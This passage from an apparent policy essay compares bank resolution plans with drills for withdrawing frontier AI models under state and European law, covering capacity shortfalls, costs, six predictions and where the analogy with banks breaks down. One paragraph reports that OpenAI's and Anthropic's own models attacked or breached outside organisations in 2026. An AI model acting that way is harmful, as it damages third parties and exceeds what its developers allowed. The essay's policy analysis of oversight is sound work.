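It reaches 40 million after five hours. The shortfall starts at 30 million an hour and shrinks steadily to zero, so over those five hours

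½ × 30 × 5 = 75 million

requests go unanswered. The plan's sentence about moving customers to the previous model gives no hint of this.

The essential users' 8 million requests would fit within the first 10 million, but only if the developer can tell which customers are essential and serve them first. If it treats everyone alike, it serves a quarter of all requests at first and refuses 6 million an hour from essential users. Citigroup had a comparable weakness in 2023, when it could not show that it could sort its derivatives by counterparty to decide which to deal with first.

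If lawmakers wanted full service for everyone within an hour, the developer would need spare capacity of 34 million requests an hour, because reloading would add the other 6 million in that time. At $3 million a year per million, the annual cost would rise from $30 million to $102 million. The developer could instead learn to reload its computers five times as fast. Because of the drill, someone has to choose between these options or decide that the target is too strict.

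Passing one withdrawal drill doesn't prove much. Citigroup's models failed when the agencies changed the inputs, so a second drill should differ from the first. The order might come on a Sunday, or the person who approves a withdrawal might be unreachable. A harder drill would bar the developer's internal tools from using the withdrawn model. If its engineers rely on that model to write code and manage its computers, they would have to carry out the withdrawal without it.

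One reasonable objection to such a drill is that a developer afraid of missing a deadline may withdraw a useful model on thin evidence, just as an early trigger might push a bank into a bankruptcy it could have avoided. The law would still need to specify who can order a withdrawal and on what grounds. Publishing the results could also help an attacker by identifying the slowest route. And no drill can recall weights that someone has stolen or that the developer has released publicly. SB 1047 had the same gap, since it covered only copies under the developer's control.

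### Six predictions

These predictions are inferences from the banking record, and their percentages are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. Each prediction assumes that the laws stay roughly as they are, unless it depends on a legal change.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The first required plans will mostly describe procedures | 90% | By the end of 2028, most large developers publish timed, independently checked results for withdrawing a model |
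| Developers will change more where a regulator names an end state and can refuse a plan | 80% | Two rounds of review under such a system produce no more change than the present laws |
| Things that regulators measure will improve more than things they don't | 80% | Audits find that containing incidents improved as much as reporting them, though nobody measured it |
| Documents will grow and authorities will later cut them | 75% for growth, 55% for a cut by 2035 | Frameworks are no longer in 2030 than in 2027, or nobody has cut the requirements by 2035 |
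| The largest developers will benefit most | 55% | Drills or audits lead smaller developers to fix more serious faults |
| Staying ready will cost money every year | 90% | Developers keep passing unannounced drills with no spare computers, staff on call or regular retesting |

### Why the first plans will mostly describe

The first American living wills led to few changes that outsiders could see, even though the banks had to explain how a resolution would succeed. The state AI laws require less, since a developer can comply by describing its approach.

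California's legislature also found, in the text of SB 53, that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry practice. A law that standardises existing documents is unlikely to change much at the companies already writing them, though it may do more at those that weren't. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may simply have thought it was good policy, but their support is also consistent with the bill placing little burden on them.

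If this prediction is wrong, the Illinois audits will most likely be the reason. If auditors reject untested procedures, developers may start testing before the law requires it. But auditors chosen and paid by the developer will probably be reluctant to ask for more than the law requires. In its own tests, the Bank of England found problems that banks' internal auditors had missed.

### Why the power to refuse matters

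American banks fixed far more faults after the joint rejections of April 2016 than after earlier criticism that carried no sanctions. The rejections came with clearer guidance, so the prediction combines the threat with the instructions. The power to reject plans might achieve less without a clear standard for the required end state, as might the standard without that power. Ring-fencing shows that a precise legal requirement can work without a plan, but lawmakers would have to know exactly which structure they wanted.

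No American state has both for AI. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework but can't reject a framework as inadequate. New York comes closest, because its office can make rules and developers may not operate without filing. The office could perhaps use that power to require more information about withdrawal procedures, but the act refers to extra reporting and publication, and it is unclear whether that would cover a compulsory drill. Europe already has the heavier sanction. If the European authorities used the threat of a recall to demand a specific withdrawal time, that would be the best early test of this prediction.

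Any such test would have to account for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their controls that summer because their own models had attacked or breached outside organisations. If both companies become much better at withdrawing models in 2027, it would be easy to credit New York's new law when the incidents may well have been the cause. Estimates of how living wills affected banks had the same problem, because new capital and liquidity rules arrived at the same time. Researchers could at least compare improvements that a law specifically required with those it did not.

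### Why measurement will steer the effort

American regulators found no liquidity weaknesses for several rounds after they asked banks to estimate each subsidiary's needs. British banks closed the main gaps in the forecasts that the Bank of England timed. Their one remaining shortcoming was in restructuring, which the Bank had examined less thoroughly. The pattern is the same in both countries, though the evidence covers only eight banks in each.

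The only measure the state laws apply to an incident is how long the developer takes to report it. Developers will probably get good at reporting quickly, since they can prepare forms, keep a lawyer on call and practise deciding whether an event qualifies. Little of this would help them notice an attack sooner or stop it faster.

A deadline that starts at discovery may discourage a developer from looking closely. New York's wording reduces this problem somewhat by starting the clock once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by putting off the decision to call something an incident. They could still run a weak monitoring system and learn the facts late. To speed up detection, lawmakers would need to measure the time between the start of an incident and its discovery, which a developer can often reconstruct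 from its records.

Measurement can also draw effort away from whatever isn't measured. The banks' derivatives models worked best for the scenario and date in the plan, because that was what examiners had looked at. If a law set a four-hour limit for withdrawing a model from the market, developers might neglect slower and less visible work, such as finding out what the model had already done. Regulators can reduce this problem by changing what they test, but they need staff who understand the systems well enough to do so.

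### Why plans will grow, and who will gain from them

Requirements for bank plans grew through successive rounds of guidance and feedback, and the FDIC now proposes to cut much of what it requires. AI frameworks could grow for similar reasons. Developers must review them every year, and New York's office may add requirements. After each serious incident, people will also see something the frameworks should have covered.

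This prediction is easier to check than it would have been for banks, because the frameworks are public. Anyone can count the unredacted words in 2027 and again in 2030. The three states' topics are nearly identical, so one framework can serve for all of them, which will slow the growth. Each state can also accept federal rules in place of some of its own, though Illinois would require those rules to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A federal law could therefore shorten the documents before they had grown much.

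The later cut is less certain because it depends on politics. Banks complained about their plans for more than a decade before the FDIC proposed its large reduction. A serious AI incident could delay a cut for years, but a government that sees the rules as a burden could cut them almost immediately.

The prediction about the largest developers is the least certain. Larger banks told GAO of more benefits from planning than smaller banks did, but the smaller banks probably gained little because their structures were simple. A small AI developer may have a model nearly as powerful as its larger rivals' but far fewer people working on safety, so its first proper drill might reveal a lot.

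The state laws will provide little evidence on this, because they require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents but not to write a framework. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The European obligations may provide more evidence, since they apply to the most advanced models regardless of the developer's revenue.

The prediction about running costs is based on both the banking record and the withdrawal example. Larger banks kept spending on their plans after the first round, and they gave up income on the cash in their subsidiaries. In AI, the closest equivalent to that cash is spare computers, which lose value much faster because they become obsolete. A developer can rent them out until it needs them, as long as it can get them back within the time limit. It also has to keep retesting its plan, because its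 staff, models and contracts change. If a developer reports that it became ready in one expensive project and has spent nothing since, it is probably no longer ready.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

Resolution plans rely on an existing legal procedure run by a judge or the FDIC. No similar procedure exists for a withdrawn AI model, and no law settles which customers should get the substitute first or what the developer must prove before bringing the model back. Without one, it is harder for a regulator to specify the end state a plan must reach, and the strongest banking results depended on a specified end state. Stopping access within a set time is one of the few end states that lawmakers could define now.

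The predictions will be hard to test because only a few developers meet the size and computing thresholds. One company's bad year could change the overall result. Eight American G-SIBs were already too few for reliable statistics, even though researchers could compare them with dozens of smaller banks.

AI systems also change faster than banks do. A G-SIB's legal structure looks much the same from one two-year filing to the next, but a developer may release several models in that time and change how it delivers them. A withdrawal drill it passed in March may not apply to the model it releases in June. This strengthens the case for frequent short tests over long descriptions, which will be out of date sooner. It also makes running costs higher than the banking record alone would suggest.

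Supervision is probably the largest difference. The Federal Reserve and FDIC had examiners with long experience of the companies and could back their demands with sanctions. State officials who receive an AI framework have none of that history and much weaker sanctions, and they may have few staff who could design a hard test. No American state has set up a system for AI as strong as the one that produced the banking results, so a state that copies only the written plan should expect results closer to those of 2013 than 2017.
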